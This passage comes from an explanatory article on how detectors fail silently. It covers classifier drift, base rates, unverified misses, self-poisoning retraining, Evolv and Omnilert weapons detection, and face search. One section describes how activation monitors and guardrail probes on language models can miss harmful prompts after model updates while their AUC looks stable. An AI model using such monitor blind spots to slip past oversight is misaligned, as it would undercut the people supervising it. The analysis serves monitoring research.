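The noise reduced the AUC from about 0.85 to 0.50, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. (Their other figures imply nearly 80%, since confident errors made up 38.4% of all comments and accuracy was 51.7%.) When the classifier was 90% confident, it was right 56% of the time.

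Confidence stayed high because of how noise enters the raw sum. With weights $w$, a constant $b$, embedding $z$ and noise $\varepsilon$, the new sum is

$$w \cdot (z + \varepsilon) + b = (w \cdot z + b) + w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

The added noise averages zero, so it raises some sums and lowers others. Suppose a toxic comment has a raw sum of 2, which the classifier flags with a confidence of 0.88. If the noise adds 5, the sum becomes 7 and the confidence rises to 0.999. If it subtracts 5, the sum becomes −3, and the classifier wrongly labels the comment harmless with a confidence of 0.95, higher than before because the sum is now farther from zero. Confidence drops only if the sum moves closer to zero, and noise has no tendency to move it there.

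Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as a drift of about 1 degree, which makes the classifier look extremely fragile. That figure is right if one adds a single vector of length 0.02 to an embedding of length 1. Their random noise, however, had a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length was about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6.$$

Random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding in so many dimensions, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. By the same calculation, noise of 0.01 turns it by about 17 degrees. The AUC fell by less than 5% at that level, so the classifier was much more robust to noise than the paper suggests.

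The paper also reports a collapse when the drift has one fixed direction, which is the case where the figure of 1 degree is accurate. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector to every embedding changes all the raw sums by nearly the same amount, so their order, and therefore the AUC, should hardly change.

A team that tracked average confidence would see the collapse, even though it could not tell which verdicts were wrong. Sahoo and colleagues argue that the average would not reliably reveal the problem, since 0.73 still looks acceptable. But the average had dropped by 0.12, and with 2,000 test comments, chance alone would move it by less than about 0.01.

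The experiment did not use a real model update or a security detector, and the paper warns that real updates may behave differently. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested real updates on similar classifiers, which read a language model's internal state to flag content such as harmful requests and private data. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the median AUC by at most 0.0062. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data, did more harm. It lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left it below 0.70 in 13.75% of cases. Real updates can thus do serious damage, though usually less than the simulated noise did.

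A classifier's verdicts can change even when its AUC is stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a threshold for classifiers of the same kind so that they flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then left it unchanged through 16 public model updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

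If an update adds 1 to every raw sum, the prompts keep their order and the AUC stays the same, but harmless prompts just below the threshold now lie above it. In one of the 18 comparisons, the false positive rate fell by half or more. A shift in that direction can let more harmful prompts through, and the operators would notice only fewer alerts.

### Errors that attackers select

Drift can cause both false alarms and misses without anyone intending it, whereas an attacker tries to cause a miss. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Under this definition, the input doesn't have to look strange or be a slightly altered version of a normal one.

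Joyce and colleagues' malware detector missed 5.52% of malicious files, which is the chance of getting through for a malicious file picked at random from their test set. Now suppose an attacker has $n$ different malicious files, can find out which of them the detector passes, and needs only one. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of having at least one that passes would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0552)^n,$$

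which is 43% for ten files and 94% for fifty. This overstates the attacker's chances where the files resemble one another, since a detector that catches one will probably catch the others. Some attackers also have no way to learn the verdict in advance. But an attacker who does learn it will use only a file that passed. Against that attack the detector's recall is zero, while its recall on the test set is still 94.48%.

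Gilmer and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once somebody optimizes for it. A low score is good evidence that a file is harmless if nobody chose the file with the detector in mind, but if attackers kept the file because it scored low, the score mainly reflects their choice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that error rates on data held back from training may not reveal such failures. The missed files may also score well below the threshold, so a team that reviews only borderline scores may never see them.

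Human guards can be deceived too, for example by disguises, as Gilmer and colleagues note. But many organizations may run the same software detection model with the same threshold, so a file that passes at one of them will pass at all of them.

Attackers are limited by the need to keep their malware working, which rules out many of the changes that might lower its score. Gilmer and colleagues also observe that the defender has a considerable advantage when the attacker has to move first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. The advantage lasts until attackers respond to the new version, and it requires someone to discover the attack. If nobody does, the malware can enter the next training set labeled as harmless, which teaches the detector to keep passing it.

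## What silent errors do to false positive and false negative rates

Suppose a company's detector examines 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins and downloads, and 100 of them are attacks. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one harmless event in a thousand. An average day then looks like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
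| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless event | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts are real, so precision is about 8%. The ten missed attacks are among the 998,910 events that raised no alert.

### Why most alerts are false

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an event is an attack once it has raised an alert:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{attack})\,P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{alert})}$$

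An alert can come from an attack or from a harmless event, so the denominator is the sum of those two probabilities. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b r}{b r + (1-b) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.083.$$

Harmless events outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1, so even a small false positive rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. Better recall barely helps, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of only 9%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one harmless event in 11,000.

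Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used this calculation to argue that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can do. He imagined a small computer installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each, a base rate of 0.002%. If the detector flags every malicious record and 0.001% of harmless ones, two thirds of its alerts are real. That share falls only to 58% if recall drops to 70%, but it falls to about 2% if the false positive rate rises to 0.1%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson doubted that any detector could keep its false positive rate at 0.001% and still catch at least half of the intrusions. He acknowledged that his base rate was a rough assumption, but the argument holds as long as attacks are very rare.

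The false positive rate can change a great deal when harmless software changes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a model that selects which new programs to send to a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious software. The model missed 0.08% of malware and sent on 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar developer tools. It sent on 29.9% of harmless programs built with tools absent from its training data. If one new program in 1,000 is malicious, these rates imply that malware makes up about half of the programs in the sandbox when the harmless programs are built with familiar tools, but only 0.3% when they are built with unfamiliar ones.

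The verdicts on events without an alert seem much more reliable, since 99.999% of them are correct in the example. Axelsson pointed out that this share stays close to 100% whatever the recall, because nearly all events are harmless, and this did not concern him. But a share that barely changes with recall is useless for discovering misses. If the detector stopped flagging anything, 99.99% of its verdicts would still be correct. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would rise slightly from 99.90%, because the false alarms would disappear.

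### When recall halves

Now suppose half of the attackers switch to a technique that the detector misses completely. It still catches 45 of the 50 attacks that use the old technique, so its recall falls from 90% to 45%. In the last column of this table, the detector instead works as well as before, but the number of attacks drops to 50.

| Per day | Before | Recall falls to 45% | Attacks fall to 50 |
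|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,090 | 1,045 | 1,045 |
| Confirmed attacks | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision of alerts | 8.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Missed attacks | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.89% | 99.90% |

The number of alerts falls by about 4%. If attacks and false alarms occurred independently and at random, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1090} \approx 33$, so a drop of 45 on a single day would not stand out. The drop would be clear from a month of counts if nothing else changed, but something else usually does. For example, a 4.5% increase in harmless traffic would add enough false alarms to cancel the drop.

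Accuracy falls by about 0.005 percentage points, which appears as 0.01 after rounding. Most teams would not see even that drop, because computing accuracy requires knowing the correct verdict for every event. A dashboard that counts each event without an alert as correct would show 99.90% before and after. The number of events examined, the processing time and the error log would not change either.

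Confirmed attacks are the most informative figure. They fall from 90 to 45 a day, far more than chance would explain, and precision falls with them. A team that investigates its alerts properly would therefore notice that something had changed, but it could not tell whether the detector had got worse or the attackers had become less active. The number of confirmed attacks depends on both:

$$\text{confirmed attacks} = \text{attacks} \times \text{recall}$$

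A detector that catches 45 attacks could have a recall of 45% on 100 attacks or 90% on 50. The team can't tell which, because it has no count of the attacks the detector missed.

A rise in the false positive rate is easier to notice. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* also trained a malware detector on three months of files, set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless ones, and tested it on each later month. The AUC never fell below 0.9986, but the actual false positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. In the worked example, 0.62% would mean about 6,200 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. The paper therefore recommends monitoring how many alerts a threshold produces as well as the AUC. This helps detect a rise in false alarms, but the alert count would hardly change if recall halved.

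The same test shows how misses can concentrate in one group. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of this malware, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. An overall recall figure would mostly reflect the known families.

### Checking only the alerts

When analysts investigate only alerts, they establish ground truth only for the events the detector flagged. This partial verification lets a team measure precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks. The team cannot measure recall, the share of attacks that raise an alert, because it doesn't know how many attacks the detector missed.

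Dividing confirmed attacks by known attacks doesn't solve the problem. If nobody discovers a miss, the result is 90/90, a recall of 100%. If the team learns of one miss in ten, perhaps because a customer complains, it knows of 91 attacks a day and calculates a recall of 99%. After the new technique appears, the team confirms 45 attacks and learns of about 5.5 others, which gives 89%. The estimate has fallen by only ten points while the real recall has halved, so the detector may still look good.

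Automatic checks can have the same gap. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a monitoring system that tests its models daily on events labeled by analysts and retrains them if accuracy falls below 90%. The system averages accuracy over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With complete labels, this check would work well in the example. Accuracy there is 90% for attacks and 99.9% for harmless events, which averages about 95%. If recall halved, the average would fall to about 72% and trigger retraining. However, a missed attack can lower the average only if an analyst has found and labeled it. If analysts label only what the models flag, the average may stay high while recall falls.

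In the original example, only about one in 100,000 events without an alert is an attack, so reading them at random would be a slow way to find the missed attacks. Audits therefore usually need to be more targeted or use planted tests.

### Late and wrong labels

Labels on the alerts can also be late or wrong. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), a study of malware detectors that update themselves, explains that sandboxes can't keep up with the files submitted each day and that human analysts are even scarcer. If correct labels take 30 days to arrive, the detector in the example will miss another 1,350 attacks before the first relevant label could change it. That label will arrive only if somebody submits one of the missed attacks for analysis.

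A wrong label changes both the recorded statistics and the number of attacks stopped. If analysts mistakenly close one in ten alerts about real attacks, they record 81 attacks a day instead of 90. The detector's recorded precision drops to 7.4%, although it made no additional errors. The detector and the analysts together now stop 81% of attacks, but nothing in the log distinguishes the nine wrongly closed alerts from the thousand correctly closed ones.

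These labels often become training data. Suppose the company retrains its detector every month, labeling confirmed attacks as attacks and all other events as harmless. The 55 misses a day make up less than 0.006% of the "harmless" class, so a random check of that class would probably find none of them. But they are more than half of all attacks and include every attack that uses the new technique, so the training data contains that technique only as an example of harmless behavior.

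Retraining can also make the detector more confident in its errors. If it first scored the new attacks at 0.3, it missed them with a confidence of only 0.7. When these attacks are labelled "harmless", each has a training loss of $-\log(1 - 0.3) \approx 0.36$, and lowering the score to 0.02 reduces that loss to 0.02. After retraining, the same attacks may pass with a confidence of 0.98. The size of the increase depends on how clearly the features separate these attacks from the known ones.

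### What happens when models train on their own verdicts

Researchers have studied this loop in detectors that use pseudo-labels, which are a model's own verdicts treated as correct labels. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, updated itself with pseudo-labels to avoid having to obtain new labels. It combined five linear models and excluded any model whose verdict differed from the group's. This can guard against one faulty model, but it offers little protection when most of the models misclassify new malware.

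*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, by Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, re-examined DroidEvolver after removing biases from its original evaluation. According to Alam and colleagues' summary of the results, a realistic share of malware was enough to make its performance drop suddenly and severely. The cause was "self-poisoning", in which wrong pseudo-labels make the model worse and the worse model produces more wrong pseudo-labels. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it relied on pseudo-labels alone.

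*MORPH* (2024) measured the effect separately from the damage caused by drift itself. DroidEvolver's linear models performed poorly as the malware changed, and updating them with their own pseudo-labels lowered the F1 score by a further 2.65%. This is direct evidence that retraining on a detector's own verdicts can be worse than not retraining. The loss is modest, though, and the F1 score combines the effects of missed malware learned as harmless and false alarms learned as malware, so it does not isolate the effect of the missed malware.

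Pseudo-labels can help if the data changes slowly. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that gradually rotate around a center. The original boundary eventually misclassifies most of the points. A model that relabels the points and retrains after each small turn can follow them, because most of its labels are right at every stage. A new attack that lands deep among the harmless events breaks this condition because the first labels are already wrong.

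Real detectors also tend to lose confidence unevenly. Alam and colleagues found that drift lowered the models' average probability for the correct class more for malware than for harmless apps. A single confidence cutoff would then accept many "harmless" pseudo-labels and relatively few "malicious" ones. They set a separate cutoff for each class and trained the model to make its confidence more realistic, and their method beat the competing ones on five collections of Android, Windows and PDF files. *LFreeDA* (2025) instead uses unlabeled recent files to help train the model that assigns the pseudo-labels. It avoids repeated rounds of self-training because errors can spread rapidly when the drift is severe.

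Human labels reduce the problem considerably. *MORPH* found that they can mitigate self-poisoning. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that having people label a well-chosen 10% of files gave results close to those of labeling every file, and that adding high-confidence pseudo-labels improved the results further. But many of these methods ask people to label the files the model is least certain about, and a file that passed with a confidence of 0.98 is unlikely to be among them.

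### Weapons scanners in Baltimore's schools

A school that scans its students for weapons also checks mainly the people who set off an alert. Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. It is meant to let people pass at their normal pace, according to Evolv's *East Baton Rouge Parish Schools* announcement. Evolv counts more than 1,300 school buildings among its users.

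Baltimore's city school system has installed an AI weapons detection system in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* gives the figures officials presented to a city committee. The scanners process about 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% trigger alerts, nearly all for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or some 750,000 in a school year of 180 days. The officials said the scanners had detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. The school system's chief of staff, Alison Perkins-Cohen, took the low count as a sign of deterrence.

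The figures give a good estimate of the false positive rate. Almost everyone who enters a school is unarmed, so the rate must be close to 30%. They say much less about recall. If $n$ weapons came through the scanners and the scanners and staff together had an independent chance $r$ of finding each one, the probability of finding none is

$$P(\text{none found}) = (1 - r)^n.$$

| Weapons brought in | Recall 90% | Recall 60% | Recall 30% |
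|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% | 34% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 0.01% | 3% |

Even a device that picked 30% of entrants at random would have a recall of 30%, if staff searched everyone it picked and found whatever they were carrying. A year without a find therefore makes it unlikely that students brought in many weapons of a kind the scanners usually detect. Students may still have brought in a few weapons that were missed, or a larger number of a type that the scanners rarely detect or that staff overlook while looking for a laptop. If no weapons came in, the scanners may have deterred students, or few students may have meant to bring any. A record of weapons found inside the schools by other means would help decide between these explanations.

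Granite School District in Utah reasoned in the same way. It called its scanners an effective deterrent and cited a drop in weapons brought onto campus, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. If the district was counting weapons that the scanners found, lower recall could also have caused the drop.

### The FTC's case against Evolv

The US Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and work more accurately than metal detectors. The complaint also alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, the scanners reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student.

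Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarizes the complaint as alleging that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity. The complaint also alleges that Evolv helped design the experiment behind a test report it had promoted as independent, and worked with the testers to remove negative information from the report.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. On December 5, a judge signed the order proposed in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or testing without reliable evidence. It also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but excluded, among others, schools that had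 run a pilot of at least 30 days or bought 15 or more units.

Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations and said the case was about past marketing language. It said that the FTC had not challenged the core effectiveness of its products, that the settlement involved no payment, and that the right to cancel affected about 4% of its installed scanners. The charges did concern advertising, but Evolv's description omits the alleged misses, an important part of the complaint that bears directly on how well the scanners work.

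Evolv also cited guns that its scanners had found at schools, and a district in Rockford, Illinois, reported finding five knives, according to NBC Chicago. These finds show that recall is above zero, but estimating it requires a test with a known number of weapons. Truth in Advertising, a consumer organization, describes a report on one such test, in which the scanners detected certain pistols 92% of the time and could not detect every knife at the sensitivity used. At that rate, Baltimore's year without a find would be strong evidence that very few such pistols came through the scanners, but weaker evidence about knives.

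### Moving the threshold

After the stabbing, school officials increased the scanners' sensitivity, in effect lowering the threshold. The FTC said the false alarm rate then rose to 50%, which KSL reports was double the earlier rate. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to detect more knives, but warned that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and might require more staff.

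Any detector whose scores for threats and harmless inputs overlap has this trade-off, and the number of false alarms that each additional catch costs depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that in the worked example the raw sums for attacks and for harmless events follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the original threshold gives the original rates:

| False positive rate | Recall | False alarms per day | Misses per day | Precision of alerts |
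|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 10,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.1% (original) | 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 100 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.001% | 54% | 10 | 46 | 84% |

Lowering the threshold from the original setting to the one in the top row catches eight more attacks but raises 9,000 more false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each extra attack caught. That may be worthwhile if a single attack can shut down a hospital, but not if the attacks are spam. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) gives two examples from Google. Gmail's users mind losing a real message more than having to delete spam, so the company accepted a false negative rate of 0.1% to keep false positives at 0.05%. When someone asks to recover a locked account, letting in a hacker is far worse than turning away the owner, so the classifier should be cautious about granting access.

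Partial verification biases the choice of threshold. In the example, raising the threshold to lower the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% cuts daily alerts from 1,090 to 174 and raises precision from 8% to 43%. The dashboard shows both improvements immediately but doesn't show the 16 additional misses. A team that tunes its detector using only what it can measure will therefore tend to set the threshold too high, until a miss causes visible harm.

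Lowering the threshold again catches only the missed attacks that score just below it. In the bell curves, most misses fall there, but an attack that the model has learned to treat as normal may score 0.02. To catch it, the team would have to flag every event that scores 0.02 or more, including the harmless ones.

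## Gun detection and face recognition in use

Gun detection software can examine only what its cameras show, so it may miss a gun because no camera pointed at it, whereas a walk-through scanner examines everyone who uses the doorway. A face recognition search can make the opposite error and return a stranger when the suspect's photograph isn't in the database.

### From camera frame to alert

Gun detection software analyzes frames, the still images that make up a video, usually from a building's existing surveillance cameras. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the software labels each object in a frame, for example as a dog, a person or a possible gun. It treats a possible gun as a candidate and gives it a score.

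*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the remaining steps at Omnilert, a Virginia company whose users include more than 600 schools. Candidates that reach a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff. If the staff pass a candidate on, school security receives an alert that can include video and an enlarged picture of the object. School officials then decide whether to call the police.

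Cameras produce so many frames that software alone would raise too many false alarms. Baltimore County's schools, which are separate from the city's, have connected more than 7,000 cameras to Omnilert. If the software examined one frame per second from each camera, it would process about 605 million frames a day. If it wrongly flagged only one frame in ten million, it would still flag about 60 a day, though several might show the same object.

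Companies differ in how much they leave to the human check. In a comparison with its competitor ZeroEyes, Omnilert says that its own software settles doubtful detections, while some other products pass more of them to reviewers. A strict software threshold gives reviewers less to check, but nobody looks at the guns that score below it. ZeroEyes told Undark that its reviewers see no live video and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. This protects privacy, but reviewers who can reject a false positive have no way to notice a gun the software missed.

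### No alert at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to Undark, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding at least one other before he killed himself. The school district had signed a two-year contract worth about $1 million with Omnilert in 2023. Omnilert's system was running that day but raised no alert about his gun.

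Nobody disputes any of this, but the explanations differ. District officials said that the shooter was too far from the cameras, as Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, reports. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun was not visible. He told Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized". (Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) attributes the explanation about distance to Omnilert instead.)

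Omnilert later said in a statement to WPLN News, reported in *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, that the district or the school had chosen to run the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. According to the company, only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. As far as the company knew, the shooter had kept the gun hidden until he reached the cafeteria.

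If the company is right, this was a coverage failure, in which no monitored camera had a view of the gun. If the gun was in the picture but too far away, it was a recognition failure, in which the software received an image of a gun and did not flag it. A gun at twice the distance covers a quarter as many pixels, and at some point too few remain to distinguish it from a phone. An operator at a dashboard would see the same thing in every row of this table:

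| What happened | What the software received | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody drew a gun | Frames without a gun | No alert |
| No monitored camera pointed at the gun | Frames without a gun | No alert |
| The gun was too small or blurred to become a candidate | Frames with a gun | No alert |
| The gun became a candidate but scored below the threshold | Frames with a gun | No alert |
| A reviewer rejected the candidate | Frames with a gun | No alert |

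The cafeteria camera's recording would show whether this was the coverage failure in the second row or one of the failures below it. If the company keeps scores below the threshold, a stored score would then show whether the software had detected a possible gun and rejected it. Neither the district's statements nor Omnilert's mention such a score, so the coverage explanation is plausible and specific but still rests mainly on the word of a company that is being sued.

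Both the district and Omnilert say the system detected the guns of police officers who arrived afterwards, and Omnilert adds that the cafeteria camera was one of the cameras that detected them. This is good evidence that the cameras and software were working, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely the software was to recognize one handgun during a 17-second shooting, because the officers had drawn their weapons in plain view and may have stayed there much longer.

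Coverage also limits what a test of the software can tell a school. Let $c$ be the chance that a monitored camera has a view of the gun, $r$ the chance that the software flags a gun in view, and $h$ the chance that the reviewer passes the alert on. Then

$$P(\text{alert}) = c \times r \times h.$$

If software flags 95% of visible guns, reviewers pass on 98% of those flags, and only a quarter of shootings at a school would happen in view of a monitored camera ($c = 0.25$), the school gets an alert in $0.25 \times 0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 23\%$ of shootings. The vendor can still truthfully advertise the 95% to that school. Monitoring a quarter of the cameras can give a higher $c$ than 0.25, since an attacker who walks through a building with a gun in hand passes several cameras.

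Full coverage might not have helped at Antioch either. Fraser told Musa that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and that an emergency response usually begins within 20 seconds. If the shooter drew the gun only when the shooting began, all ten shots could have been fired before a response began. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a critic of the technology, says shooters often hide their weapons until shortly before they use them.

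### The lawsuit

Antonyous Henin, a student the shooter hit in the arm, sued on May 1, 2026. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* names the defendants as Omnilert and System Integrations, the Tennessee company that installed the system. According to Security Business, the complaint accuses Omnilert of defective design, failing to warn about known limitations, and misrepresenting its product. It accuses the installer of negligently configuring and positioning the cameras. Omnilert had yet to answer the allegations in court when WPLN News reported on the case.

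A coverage failure would not necessarily clear Omnilert. Security Business points out that the company could be liable if it failed to tell schools how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance to the weapon, even if the software worked as designed. Omnilert had advertised that its system could detect firearms "before a shot is fired" and offered "unparalleled reliability". After the shooting, it reportedly removed references to reliability from its website and added a disclosure about false alerts. Henin's lawyers treat these edits as an admission, but a court might not let them use the edits to prove liability, because the rules of evidence protect companies that make improvements after an accident.

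The district has since added Omnilert to more cameras and installed Evolv's scanners in its middle and high schools. Omnilert now recommends running the software on all eligible cameras where feasible, which would reduce coverage failures but not recognition failures.

### False alarms in Florida and Pennsylvania

On December 9, 2025, ZeroEyes flagged a student in camouflage who was carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes' staff are supposed to confirm each detection before the company notifies a school or the police. The staff approved this one, and police received a report of a man in the building holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle.

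The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms without finding anyone. According to Zalaznick, in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, dispatchers then looked at the flagged image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. (WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) instead credits officers who reviewed the security cameras.) If Zalaznick's version is right, the image the reviewers approved contained enough information to raise doubt. The reviewers were a poor check on this error because the software had chosen their picture for its resemblance to a person with a gun, and the student's pose probably misled them too.

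ZeroEyes' co-founder Sam Alaimo denied that the company had made an error. He told the Washington Post, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that sending police was better than not sending them. The alert was still a false positive, since there was no gun. But Alaimo has a reasonable argument about the decision. If $p$ is the probability that the object is a gun, $L_m$ the harm from ignoring a real gun and $L_f$ the harm from a false alarm, sending police does less expected harm when

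$$p > \frac{L_f}{L_f + L_m}.$$

If ignoring a real gun is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, police should respond whenever the probability of a gun exceeds 1%, even though up to 99 out of 100 alerts near that threshold would be false. The threshold depends heavily on $L_f$, the harm from a false alarm, which includes the danger of armed officers confronting a child, as students allege happened over a bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School in Maryland.

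In Pennsylvania, false alarms stopped a weapon detector before a school came to depend on it. CurvePoint, a Pittsburgh company, makes a system called Wi-AI that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for weapons. Sensors near a school's entrance measure how people and the things they carry disturb the radio waves, and the software searches for disturbances associated with weapons. Because radio waves pass through cloth, the system can in principle detect a hidden gun, which no camera can do. But metal strongly reflects radio waves whether it is part of a gun or a water bottle.

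CurvePoint (2026) announced in March that another Pennsylvania school district had agreed to install its Wi-AI system at four doors, and said that it had built the system for real-world school settings. Installation at Hempfield Area High School had begun in December 2025. CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* reports that the district postponed the launch, which had been due in late September 2026. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system produced many false positives on binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

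The district had hoped for an accuracy of 95%, and the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the result was "not near 95%". Even 95% accuracy, if it meant a false positive rate of 5%, would have given a school with 1,000 students 50 false alarms every morning. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said environmental conditions had made the system less reliable. He described Hempfield as a test site and said the company was not currently supporting any operational deployments. The school kept its existing walk-through detector. The trial revealed the problem with false alarms, which staff can check by looking in a bag, but the reports give no figure for missed weapons.

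### What independent tests exist

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the recall and false positive rate of Omnilert or ZeroEyes in working schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that researchers don't yet know how valid they are in the real world. The National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, which is federal, reviewed ZeroEyes in 2023. According to Gizmodo, the evaluators doubted that it could work without high-quality images and complained that the company had provided no accuracy data.

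ZeroEyes' *What Should You Expect From Our Gun Detection Technology?* presents a designation from the US Department of Homeland Security as the best validation metric in the industry. The company says the department reviews how a vendor builds, deploys and manages its software. Such a review can be rigorous without measuring how many guns the software misses. A company release in Police Magazine (2026) claims more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023, and Undark reports that the total includes fake guns. Like the number of guns that Evolv's scanners found, that total gives neither recall nor precision.

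The Escondido Union School District's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* describes the California district's own test of the software at two sites, where officers walked in front of cameras with weapons drawn. An older camera at an entrance produced three slow detections. A lobby camera produced seven, though the district had expected many more. In one picture, the software flagged an officer's handgun in the foreground but missed a clearly visible rifle behind it.

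The software detected nothing on a car park camera. EUSD accepted that one officer's rifle was too far away, in a part of the picture with about 20 pixels per foot, where a seven-inch handgun would be about 12 pixels long. But another officer on the same camera had also drawn a weapon, and the district wanted to know how the software had missed it. These were recognition failures, since the guns were in view. The test shows that software can miss a gun in plain view of a working camera, but it was small and the software is now four years old. The district also counted detections but not the opportunities for detection, so recall can't be calculated.

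### How a face search works

A face search starts with a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, and compares it with a gallery of known people, such as a state's driver's license photographs. A neural network turns each face into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. Training moves vectors of the same person closer together and vectors of different people further apart. A common measure of how close two vectors $u$ and $v$ are is the cosine of the angle between them:

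$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The software computes this similarity between the probe and every face in the gallery, then ranks the gallery from most to least similar. Suppose the suspect's own photograph comes first at 0.71 and a stranger's comes second at 0.68. If the suspect's photograph were not in the gallery, the stranger's would come first, still at 0.68. A search without a threshold always returns a closest candidate, whether or not the suspect is in the gallery. It makes the same closed-world assumption as a classifier, with the people in the gallery as the classes.

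A threshold allows the software to report that nobody matches, but the chance of a false match still grows with the gallery. If $f$ is the probability that a randomly chosen stranger reaches the threshold and the gallery holds $N$ strangers whose results are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one false match}) = 1 - (1 - f)^N.$$

With $f$ at one in a million, which sounds very safe, the results are:

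| People in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

To keep the chance at 1% with ten million people, $f$ would have to be about one in a billion. That requires a higher threshold, which also rejects more true matches.

### Why similarity is not a probability of identity

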